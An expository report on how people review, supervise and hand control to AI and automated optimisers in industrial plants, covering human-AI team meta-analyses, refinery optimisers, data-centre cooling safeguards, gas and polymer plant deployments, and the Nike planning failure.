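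People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would score at about the 74th percentile of people working without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

For a plant, the average is less useful than the separate results for cases where the AI did better alone and cases where people did. The combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better, and 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better.

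Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Of every 100 hotel reviews, the AI classified 73 correctly and 27 wrongly. Since the final score was 69, people must have introduced four more errors than they corrected, for instance by correcting nine and introducing 13. Of every 100 birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. It is therefore realistic to expect a reviewer who is better at the task than the model to catch 60% of its errors. A reviewer who is worse at it may catch far fewer, or may catch that many but also reject many more good proposals.

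This is a problem for rules that require human approval, because companies tend to automate the decisions that the model makes better than the operator, and those are the decisions on which a human check is most likely to lower the average result. Review can still be worthwhile if a few errors do far more harm than the rest, but experiments that score every error alike can't measure that benefit.

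The same pattern appears with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they excluded simple predictive models, which most plants use. Still, hardly any of the experiments had been in the 2024 analysis, so the new results are fairly independent confirmation.

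### Over-reliance and unjustified rejection

Reviewers both accept wrong proposals because the software made them (over-reliance) and turn down good ones (unjustified rejection). The delay example shows how unjustified rejection can lead to over-reliance.

With the guessed figures, 5 of every 100 proposals are wrong, and the planner reviewing them catches 3. The planner also rejects 10% of the 95 good proposals, or about 9.5, so 76% of the 12.5 rejections are mistakes. A planner who later learns that three out of four objections were unfounded will reasonably object less often. Approving everything would be faster and still right 95% of the time. Review can therefore become a formality without anyone being lazy, because the model is rarely wrong.

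Some reviewers instead rely too little on a model, even when it is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgement when both drew on some of the same information. A planner makes the second mistake by counting a model's prediction as separate confirmation of their own view when both rely on the same vibration sensor.

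Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. If the automation worked well, switching to manual probably made control worse on average, but it may also have been the only practice the operators got at running the process themselves.

### Watching instead of approving

A supervised system acts without waiting for approval, so people rejecting good proposals is less of a problem. The hard part for the supervisor is noticing a rare bad action in time and understanding the plant well enough to choose a better one.

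Automatic control makes faults harder to notice because it compensates for them, as with the drifting sensor in the timber kiln. Bainbridge warned that this can hide a failure until it is beyond control, and she wanted the automatic system to monitor its own corrections for unusual movements.

Understanding what a process is doing takes longer. According to Bainbridge, manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. The reactor that heats by 2 °C a minute goes from 80 °C to its limit of 95 °C in seven and a half minutes, half of Bainbridge's minimum of 15. She recommends that a plant shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap. In her view, a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. If no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure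 are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slower failures, thoroughly rehearsed responses can give operators time to think.

Giving the supervisor one real decision may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment on weapon targeting, the computer found and identified the target. People who kept the final decision to release the weapon responded faster in a monitoring task than people under full automation. This fits the finding that the loss grows when software takes over decisions, although aiming a weapon is very different from running a reactor.

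Drivers of partly automated cars are also supervisors, and the evidence about them is more extensive but less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe conflicting earlier results. Some studies found that drivers' workload was about the same as in manual driving, while others found that it moved away from a good level. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often once the system was on.

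### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The control-room experiment with the most detailed recent results used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people with an average age of 25, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that ranked alarms and filtered out the less important ones. The third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had AI support, which detected a fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. Participants carried out all the steps themselves, so the AI worked in advisory mode.

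Each person dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and in the second the tank's main nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms, and the operator had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes. The analysis covers 87 people.

| Fault | Effect of ranking the alarms | Effect of adding AI support |
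|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | No significant difference | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, milder consequences |
| Cooling fails, with an alarm flood | Fewer errors, longer time before overheating | No significant difference in times or errors |

Putting the procedures on screen mattered less. It shortened the response to the first fault but didn't significantly change the number of errors in any of the three faults.

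The AI support helped with the two simpler faults, where people needed to know quickly what had failed and what to do next. It probably also reduced the number of alarms because people fixed the fault before it set off more alarms. In the alarm flood, its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms, which could mean that they were paying attention or just clearing the screen. Amazu and colleagues warn against relying too much on such support in complex situations.

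AI support didn't significantly change the error rate for any of the faults, but with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. If the true error rate had fallen from 30% to 10%, a comparison of this size would have detected the change less than half the time. The drop in errors when alarms were ranked during the alarm flood (p = 0.034) could be due to chance, because Amazu and colleagues ran almost 100 significance tests, and about five would come out positive even if none of the support made any difference. The gains in speed are far too strong to explain this way.

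The participants' opinions didn't match their performance. People with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated their procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, including the group with AI. Plants that choose a system by asking operators which they like may therefore not get the one operators work fastest with.

In another simulated control room, AI recommendations reduced operators' mental workload, but operators could become less aware of the situation as they came to depend on the guidance. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues (2025) had 47 participants test a system that adapts its help to the state of both the plant and the operator. The researchers expect it to be most useful for junior operators in training and when many alarms arrive at once, a situation in which ordinary AI support had added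 little.

### Remedies and their measured effects

In theory, showing the operator how confident the model is should direct attention to the doubtful proposals. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. The 2026 update links explanations to a larger improvement over people alone, but it doesn't report a gain over whichever did better alone, people or AI. Both analyses compare different experiments, so a good display could still help where a typical one doesn't. But no display can help if the confidence figure is misleading, as it would have been for the neural networks in the vinyl acetate study.

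Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She gave no figures for how much practice is enough. Half an hour of manual control would take up about 6% of an eight-hour shift, and control would probably be worse during that time, but the plant's records would gain some of the variation needed to retrain the model. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basics of how a plant behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. They can't use either to rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, and for those Bainbridge recommended training in general problem-solving strategies.

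A third remedy makes reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. This should prevent them from simply agreeing, and it keeps them in practice. In the closest thing to a test, a 1980 study by Ephrath that Bainbridge reports, performance was worse with computer assistance because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Deciding independently also takes as long as deciding without a model, so in the late-batch example it could use up much of the saving. This remedy seems better suited to restructuring decisions, where an extra day hardly matters.

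Dividing the work between people and AI has had the best results so far. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues had more experiments to analyse in 2026 and found that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone (p = 0.005) and with whichever of people or AI did better alone (p = 0.031). They call this analysis exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

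In the late-batch example, the technician could report what is wrong with machine A and leave the choice of machine to the software, which does that calculation better.

### Students and short sessions

Most of these experiments used students, including 14 of the 18 in the meta-analysis on stages of automation. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* explains that licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit because of their shifts and constant training. Its participants were 23 male students with an average age of under 20.

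Experiments on students may overstate how useful AI support would be to experts, since people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. They also can't show loss of skill, because students don't have years of manual experience to lose. Few studies compare students with experts, even where both are available. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* compares student controllers with instructors, and it describes research on how the two groups differ in workload and acceptance of AI as quite insufficient.

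Short sessions don't test the effects of boredom. In the formaldehyde experiment, the tank faults began one minute after the start, and the reactor run ended after 18 minutes. Attention to a quiet display declines over about half an hour, so these sessions ended before the problem that worried Bainbridge could appear. The participants were also alert beginners who knew that something was about to happen, while a night-shift operator may be an expert who has seen nothing happen for weeks.

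*Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study* notes that control-room research relies mostly on simulations, concentrates on short-term errors, and has no agreed way to compare results. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* states that there is no known standard method for judging whether assistance systems in control rooms work.

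The formaldehyde plant experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because its three faults were all in the equipment and none was designed to involve wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) has a more suitable design. Thirty-five physicians and other clinicians worked through 12 simulated emergencies, three without AI, three with AI information, and six with both AI information and recommendations. The researchers deliberately made some of the recommendations wrong, so the simulated system was 75% accurate.

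A plant could repeat this experiment on its training simulator with its own operators, but it would have to choose the error rate carefully. People who see one wrong recommendation in four soon become suspicious. A planner whose model is right 95% of the time has much less reason to be suspicious, and would have to review about 200 proposals to see ten wrong ones.

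## Plants where models act and plants where they advise

Computers have been changing refinery settings without human approval since 1959. That record is long enough to show whether a plant still uses a model after three years, which experiments lasting 18 minutes can't show. Many of the refinery systems worked well when they were new, but operators later switched them off.

### Refineries since 1959

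Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, dates the first industrial control system built around a digital computer to March 1959, at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The computer ran a polymerisation unit, which joins small molecules into larger ones. It read 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five outputs moved the reactor's feed valves directly, and the other nine changed the setpoints of analogue controllers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, the unit became more efficient and spending on replacement catalyst fell, but the museum gives no figures.

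Plants have had to choose between automatic action and advice for almost as long as they have had computers. In November 1962, Imperial Chemical Industries gave a computer direct control of a soda ash plant at Fleetwood in Lancashire. The system had 224 measurements and 98 control loops, and it ran for three years. Other early systems calculated better settings and left operators to enter them. Engineers worried that computers in direct control would fail, so many early schemes kept analogue controllers on the critical loops. Some of these controllers took over automatically if the computer missed a deadline for updating its output, an early example of a fallback controller.

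Optimisation was harder. In the early 1960s, engineers wanted computers to keep a plant on its most profitable path during start-ups and upsets, but their plant models were too inaccurate and their computers too weak. Decades later, Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining*, an undated trade article, counted about 5,000 advanced control applications worldwide but only 100 or so large optimisers in refining. Refiners had lacked good models of their main reactors and reliable ways to estimate the properties of oil streams.

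The article also mentions that refiners often used the optimiser's model offline to study a new feed, a new catalyst or a change of equipment, and that these studies could easily be more profitable than the live connection. A company that buys an optimiser for closed-loop control may therefore get most of the value from using the model offline, for slow decisions that people make anyway.

### Switched off, or left on with nothing to do

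A computer can control a process automatically only as long as the operators let it. An engineer's memoir, the Computer History Museum's *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), describes a mill where an IBM 1800 computer adjusted the setpoints of analogue controllers. Several optimising routines worked, but the engineer often found operators running the processes by hand, and in the end the computer did little more than collect data.

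Refineries had similar trouble with model predictive control. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports that predictive controllers and optimisers commonly delivered only half of their original value within three years. Of the predictive controllers, 25% failed within months and another 40% within about three years. A further 25% kept working with reduced benefits, and only 10%, which had good support and online monitoring, delivered more than at the start. These percentages call for some caution because they are hard to check and the article leads into a case study of monitoring software.

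They also seem inconsistent with two surveys in the same article, in which advanced controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and 77% of the time in ethylene plants. One likely explanation is that a controller can be on and still achieve almost nothing.

In *Switching off*, Boder, who runs a control consultancy, describes a refinery that called him in to look at an optimiser on its catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Operators had switched the optimiser off and left it off for quite a while. They had also gradually narrowed the permitted ranges of most flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimiser could no longer improve anything. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

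Each narrowing of a controller's limits can be reasonable by itself. Suppose the best temperature at the top of a distillation column moves between 82 and 88 °C as the feed changes, and the controller may use anything from 80 to 90 °C. After a bad night, an operator restricts it to 84–86 °C, and nobody widens the range again. The controller still counts as running, but it can no longer adjust fully to changes in the feed.

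Operators have good reasons for switching a controller off, too. A fouled heat exchanger or a sticking valve can make the controller's model wrong. A plant that used to sell everything it could make may now need to cut costs, which takes the controller to limits nobody tested. Sometimes the controller leaves out a limit operators care about, or the engineers who built it have moved on to another project and a new shift was never trained. If one part of a large controller works badly, operators tend to switch off the whole controller, so Boder prefers smaller ones.

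He describes two policies. Most plants let operators change nearly all of the limits, while a few let them only switch the controller on or off and change the essential limits. The second policy prevents gradual narrowing of the limits and forces engineers to deal with faults, because operators can no longer work around them. It also keeps good operators from improving the limits. A compromise would let operators narrow any range immediately but restore the old range after, say, a week unless someone gives a reason to keep the new one.

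### A thousand runs at a Brazilian refinery

An operator who switches off an optimiser may not lose much profit. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examines two commercial optimisers on crude oil distillation units in Brazil, including 1,000 runs that one of them made in three months. In 403 of those runs, the software failed to fit its model to the plant's data. In the others, the median forecast profit increase from the new setpoints was 0.01%.

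The study then compared the profit at the start of each run with the profit that the previous run had forecast. The median difference was negative, so the plant fell short of the forecast at least half the time. When the forecast gain is a hundredth of a per cent, even a tiny shortfall turns it into a loss. Both profits come from the optimiser's model, so they don't show what the refinery earned, but forecasts that are too high this often are a poor reason to keep moving setpoints.

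Part of the trouble was that the optimiser needed data from a settled plant. The software's strict statistical test almost never found the plant settled, partly because the test is too sensitive for this kind of data. Users had therefore set a tolerance that made the software treat the plant as settled nearly all the time, even when flows were still changing. The optimiser also re-estimated the composition of the crude oil in each run. Many of these estimates commonly moved by as much as 20% between runs about an hour and a half apart, although the refinery changed its crude only about once a week.

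Much of what the optimiser sent to the controllers was therefore probably noise, like a scheduler's repeated switches between two equally good sequences. A person approving each set of setpoints would have had trouble noticing this, because every successful run predicted a gain.

Leaving an optimiser in advisory mode keeps its noise from reaching the plant, but operators may not use its advice. An engineer interviewed in Control's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* thinks advisory optimisers hardly ever bring lasting benefits, while closed-loop ones have paid for themselves in under a month to two years. The workload alone might explain this. A typical refinery optimiser has 25 outputs, so operators would have to consider 400 setpoints a day if it ran every hour and a half. Running it once a day, still within the range of hours to days that Dake and colleagues give for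 such systems, would reduce that to 25 and make advice much more practical.

According to PTQ's *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025), refiners still underuse their controllers and optimisers, or turn them off when the models drift.

### Google's operators ask for less advice

Google also gave software direct control of cooling in its data centres because following the software's advice was too much work. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, which operators checked and entered themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the system, for instance that spreading the cooling over more machines could save energy. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether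 they could have the savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

The new system runs a cycle every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who needed two minutes to check and enter each set of recommendations would spend more than nine and a half hours a day doing so. Each cycle follows the same steps as the reactor loop, but the forecasts come from neural networks in Google's cloud, which receive readings from thousands of sensors. The software chooses the permitted combination of actions with the lowest forecast energy use and sends it back to the data centre, where the local control system checks it before carrying it out.

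Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two apply before a command takes effect. The software discards any action whose predicted result is uncertain, and both the cloud software and the local system check the rest. The cloud and the plant stay connected at all times, and the system continuously monitors for broken limits. The other four safeguards are for leaving AI control. The system switches to a neutral state automatically if it breaks a limit, the handover is gradual so that the equipment doesn't jolt, the older rule-based control is ready to take over, and an operator can override the AI at any time.

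Operators also set the limits within which the software works. Google kept these limits narrow at first, which made the system safer but reduced the savings.

When direct control began, the cooling system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control. Nine months later, it used about 30% less. Energy use therefore fell by about a fifth in those nine months, from 88% of its original level to about 70%. These figures exclude the electricity used by the servers.

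The figures are the company's own, and they compare the data centres with their own past. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, but other things may also have changed, such as the equipment or the load. The published graph shows an average over the previous twelve months, which evens out the seasons but means that the 12% at the launch must describe months when the software was not yet in direct control. The software's advice may already have achieved some of that 12%.

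### Alternate days in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a much more careful test of a similar system. A team from DeepMind, Google and the building controls supplier Trane ran it at a chiller plant that cools several university buildings and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

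At each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated days for three months, so both had roughly the same weather and mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover, because the plant was still reacting to the previous controller. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. With the AI in control, one plant used 9% less energy and the other used 13% less.

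Both controllers acted without approval, so the test shows how much a better model saved in a closed loop. The test was fairly hard because Trane had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand. Savings were larger in cool weather and when demand was low. On hot, busy days the machines ran close to full capacity, which left less to decide. The three months fell between the warm and cold seasons, so the average over a full year could be different. Savings grew during the test, but the researchers also fixed software and the weather became more favourable, so the growth doesn't prove that the AI was learning.

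The method is close to the one Google used in its data centres. Every five minutes, the software considers about 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. A group of neural networks forecasts the energy use of each one and the values of 24 readings that have to stay within limits. A combination stays on the list only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

for every such reading with an upper limit u. Here μ is the average of the networks' forecasts, σ is how much they disagree, and α sets how much caution the disagreement calls for. Suppose the cooling water may not get warmer than 7 °C and α is 1. A forecast of 6.6 °C with a spread of 0.3 passes, but the same forecast with a spread of 0.5 doesn't. The software usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest energy use after adding a similar margin. Now and then it tries one whose effect is uncertain, to learn from the result.

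Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant, so they could not test this kind of control in simulation beforehand. They had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, and these had the same defect as the records of the warehouse that always corrects by the same rule. The controller had used the same settings so often that the networks learned to ignore the settings. The networks still predicted energy use well, because weather and demand explained most of it, but they were useless for choosing a setting.

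The researchers found this by testing the networks on simple questions with known answers, such as how energy use should change if the chilled water is half a degree Fahrenheit warmer. They used separate parts of the network for different forecasts and preferred to train on data from days when the AI was in control, when the settings had varied more. Such tests seem worth running at any plant where staff want to retrain a model on old records.

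People did little work approving settings in this closed loop, but a great deal writing down the limits. Building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the readings. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the researchers had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. The AI broke the limits on readings about as often as the old controller did. For a while, some of those limits were so tight that neither controller could keep to them.

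Luo and colleagues also did not let the system choose the order in which the chillers switch on. That order can change only every few weeks, because each chiller has to do its share of the running over that time. The choice isn't especially dangerous, but it was a poor fit for a system that retrains every day and decides every five minutes.

Little more public evidence has come from the research since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as field experiments, not as a lasting, broad rollout. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions work best from the results of its own actions. The survey doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed case because the system might be a form of predictive control, although Luo and colleagues call the two algorithms similar. For the people running a plant, the label matters less than the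 missing measurements, since a three-month trial can't show how often operators would have narrowed the limits by the third year.

### From a simulator to a gas plant

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has used reinforcement learning in chemical and gas plants, where a bad command can do more harm than in an office building. In 2022, it announced that its software had controlled part of a chemical plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, for 35 days. A trial of that length covers many ordinary changes in feed and weather, but if a serious upset happens about once a year, it has a 91% chance of not including one.

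Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes the next, larger step, in which Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco put several AI agents in control of the acid gas removal unit at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses a liquid called amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then cleans the amine with steam for reuse. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

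Yokogawa first built a detailed simulator of the plant, where the agents learned and engineers could see how they handled disturbances and limits. The agents then took over the real unit one part at a time. Finally, engineers connected them to the plant's existing control system without changing its safety functions or interlocks. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks a dangerous action, such as opening a valve while a pump is off, no matter who or what gives the command.

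The agents learned from a simulator, which is itself a model of the process, so the trade article's claim that the algorithm needs no predefined model is true only in a narrow sense, of the finished controller. If the simulator models the amine incorrectly, the agents may learn the wrong responses, and the gradual rollout gives people a chance to notice. The article also says the agents adapt to situations that their training didn't include. Plant operators would want this claim tested most, but the article reports no test of it.

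The companies' preliminary figures show reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. Operators also reported a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. The article doesn't give the baseline or the length of the comparison. If the incoming gas happened to contain 10% less acid gas than before, the unit would need roughly 10% less amine and steam with no change in its control. Comparing days with and without the agents, as in the two buildings, would settle the question, and it would be easy to do because the old controls are still there.

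### Policies that operators will accept

At Google and Fadhili, people decided when a new controller was ready. Liveline Technologies, an American company, has also automated much of that decision. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which has been running on polymer lines in several car industry plants since 2023.

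Each product on each line has a pair of models. The first forecasts how the process will behave, for example how heater temperatures and screw speed will affect the size of a part. The second is a control policy that learns to choose setpoints by trial and error on the first model. If the forecasting model changes, the policy may no longer suit it. A plant with 20 products on 10 lines can have 200 pairs, which is too many for engineers to keep up to date by hand.

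Once a week, the software checks which pairs need retraining because results have worsened, someone has changed the equipment, or enough new data have come in. It trains several versions of the forecasting model and tests them on production runs left out of training. If the best version passes, the software trains several policies on it and tests those in the same way. If nothing passes, a PID controller runs the line. This standard, simple controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error, and how fast the error is changing. It runs in parallel all the time and also takes over if the policy outputs a setpoint outside the permitted range or an operator overrides the policy.

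About 78% of retrained models pass. With 3.2 retraining rounds per product each quarter, 200 pairs would go through about 640 rounds in three months, or almost 50 a week. Nobody could review that many new controllers carefully. So the approval that matters here is that of the test itself, and in particular of the score that picks the winning policy:

score = 0.3·R + 0.2·C_pk − 0.5·|Δ|

R is the reward the policy earned for staying near its targets and inside its limits. C_pk compares the spread of a measurement with the distance to the nearest limit. If a part should be 100 mm long, may be 2 mm longer or shorter, and varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, then C_pk is 2/(3 × 0.5), or about 1.33. Δ is the average difference between the setpoints the policy suggests and the ones the plant actually used. Gu and colleagues call it the operator-trust term, and it has the largest weight in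 the formula.

The idea is sensible, given how many refinery controllers ended up switched off. A policy is useless if operators override it, however well it tests. But the term also makes it harder for a policy to improve on what operators already do. If every shift has always run a heater 10 degrees too hot, a policy that corrects this is penalized. As printed, the formula also averages the differences before dropping their signs. A policy that sets the heater 10 degrees too high half the time and 10 degrees too low the other half would get no penalty, although operators would probably object to it more than to a steady change.

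The reported results warrant even more caution. All five researchers work for Liveline, which paid for the study, and the figures come from its internal dashboards. The main result is that C_pk was 28 to 45% higher than Gu and colleagues estimated it would have been in an uncontrolled process. They made that estimate by feeding the recorded setpoints into the forecasting model, not by running the process uncontrolled, and the model gets the direction of a change right 78% of the time. The policy was trained on the same kind of model, so an error in the model could make the policy look better than it is.

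The learned policies had an average C_pk between 3.37 and 3.81, only 10 to 25% higher than the 3.05 of a well-tuned PID controller. At 3.05, the nearest limit is more than nine standard deviations from the average, so for a typical measurement almost no parts would be faulty with either controller. A smaller spread can still be useful, for instance by letting a plant aim for slightly thinner parts and save material, but the paper doesn't report such savings.

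The evidence for the trust term comes from one plant, where Liveline switched the term off for six months. Operators overrode 23% of the policies, even though these had passed every other test. Gu and colleagues report 15 policies. Three out of 15 is 20% and four is 27%, so 23% isn't a whole number of policies. Perhaps the percentage counts something else, but they don't explain it. With three or four overrides out of 15, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 55%. They also give no override rate with the term on, so there is nothing to compare the 23% with.

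They report no safety incidents caused by the learned policies since 2023. They also mention an early deployment in which the policy's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and the PID controller took over without stopping production. Other plants can rely on the evidence for this fallback more easily than on anything else in the paper, because it doesn't depend on how anyone calculated the baseline.

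### Evonik's operators keep the last word

Evonik, a German chemical company, has so far used its models only to give advice. In November 2026, Chemical Processing reported that Evonik Oxeno, the company's C4 chemicals business, was using AI models in live production at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models combine the physics of the process with patterns learned from more than a million simulations that Evonik had run in advance. They recommend operating conditions within seconds, while a full simulation can take too long to be useful during a shift.

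One model is for a distillation column that separates 1-butene, a raw material for plastics, from a mixed stream. Operators review its recommendations on a dashboard and make the changes themselves. After the dashboard came into use in late 2024, daily steam consumption fell by 6% on average, and the product stayed within its specifications.

That is a before-and-after comparison, like Google's. Lower production, a purer feed or milder weather can also reduce daily steam use, and a new display of energy use may make operators pay more attention to steam even when they ignore the recommendations. That extra attention would still save money, but a plant could get it without the AI. Even so, a 6% saving from advice alone doesn't fit well with the view that advisory optimisers hardly ever bring lasting benefits, and it will be a counterexample if it lasts another few years.

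Advice may work better at Evonik than it did at Google because the operators probably have fewer changes to make. A column whose feed changes occasionally doesn't need new settings every five minutes. Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to its control systems automatically, so it may soon have both advice and automatic control on similar processes. If it alternates between them before switching over completely, it could measure the difference, which none of the other companies has done.

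### What each gain was compared with

| System | What happens without approval | What people decide | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling settings every five minutes | The limits, and when to leave AI control | 12%, later about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling | The same data centres before AI control |
| Two buildings, Luo and colleagues | Chiller settings every five minutes | The 83 limits and the order of the chillers | 9% and 13% less energy | A tuned rule-based controller on alternate days |
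| Fadhili gas plant | Control of the acid gas removal unit | The steps of the rollout, and occasional interventions | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated |
| Liveline's polymer lines | Setpoints and the choice of new models | Weights, thresholds and overrides | C_pk 28–45% higher, or 10–25% higher than with PID | A simulated uncontrolled process, and PID |
| Evonik's 1-butene column | Only the calculation | Every change | 6% less steam a day | The time before the dashboard |

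The two buildings have by far the best comparison, and their gains are moderate. Google's 30% may well be real, but 9 to 13% is a safer estimate for a new plant using this kind of control, and the estimate should be lower for a plant that usually runs at full capacity.

None of the five cases shows how much of the gain comes from acting automatically. Luo and colleagues compared one closed loop with another. Google started with advice and later moved to direct control, but its graph doesn't separate the two. A plant needs to know how much it would lose if the same model only gave advice. It could find out by letting the model act on one day and advise on the next, then comparing the results in the same way as in the two buildings. It should also record how many recommendations operators carried out and how long they took, so that it can tell whether a lost benefit came from bad advice or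 from slow or skipped changes.

The kinds of decisions are more alike than the measurements. In the four closed loops, the software changed settings within an existing process, while people wrote the limits, chose what to reward and kept a way to take back control. The software did not choose new equipment or move production to another site in any of these cases. These systems are therefore good evidence for letting a model make fast, repeated corrections, but they provide almost no evidence about letting one restructure a plant.

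### How often companies let AI act

It is hard to say how common such systems are. TechTarget cites a qualitative study from 2026 which found that many industrial companies still face obstacles to using AI agents in production, though a study of this kind cannot show how many. Companies struggle to verify what an agent produces, and the same request can give different results. Agents often lack knowledge of the particular plant, and there are few agreed standards for approving them. For now, they mostly coordinate work around the machines, for instance by checking whether a spare part is in stock or suggesting which technician to send.

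A Finnish market survey by Advania, Lindfors's company, had a similar result for industrial networks. According to ETN, AI has a very small independent role in managing them. Companies that use it want to know beforehand what it proposes to do, why, and what the risks are. Then they either make the change themselves or let the AI make it, which is approval mode. ETN's article gives no percentages either, and the results may differ for controlling temperatures and flows.

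Both sources are about newer AI tools and leave out the thousands of predictive controllers that have been moving setpoints in refineries for decades, usually without anyone calling them AI. A company could truthfully tell a survey that it lets no AI act on its own, even though a model adjusts its distillation columns every minute.

Suppliers' announcements are no better as a measure. In October 2026, Honeywell said it would install an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria to identify what limits production and to support people's decisions. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced plans for agents that would monitor control systems and help with security and energy use. These announcements describe plans, and Honeywell's platform is meant to advise people.

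Suppliers also present advice as a stage on the way to automatic control. A trade article on one AI platform in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes controllers that start in advisory mode, so that operators can compare the recommendations with their own intuition before anyone lets the controllers act automatically. Given what happened in the refineries, the most useful survey would count how many controllers get past that stage and how many are still acting three years later, within limits wide enough to let them adjust the process.

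## Case reports of failed automatic actions and failed human decisions

When operators switch off a refinery optimiser, the company loses some profit and hardly anyone outside it hears about it, but some failures are too large to stay private. Nike lost sales in 2001 after trouble with new planning software, the Hatch nuclear plant shut down automatically in 2008 because data had gone missing, and 15 people died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 after operators overfilled a tower. Enough is public about each case to examine whether a virtual test or a reviewer would have caught the mistake.

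### Nike's shortages and surpluses

In late February 2001, Nike warned investors that its quarterly profit would fall short. It had recently introduced software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan supply. When a shoe company orders from its factories based on a forecast, an error in the forecast leaves it with the wrong shoes months later. IT World Canada's *Nike blames financial snag on supply chain project* quotes Nike's chairman, Philip Knight, as saying that "complications" with the new systems and processes had led to shortages of some products, too many of others, and late deliveries.

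According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike to Miss Forecasts for Third Quarter*, Nike expected to earn 34 to 38 cents a share, while analysts had expected 53. The Los Angeles Times' *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001) puts lost shoe sales at $80 million to $100 million. The trade magazine Baseline later reported a profit of $97 million for the quarter, at least $48 million below forecast. This shortfall of about a third fits Nike's earlier warning. A Wall Street analyst gave a figure of $400 million, but according to the finance magazine CFO, that was the cost of a wider project that included i2's software, not the damage to Nike.

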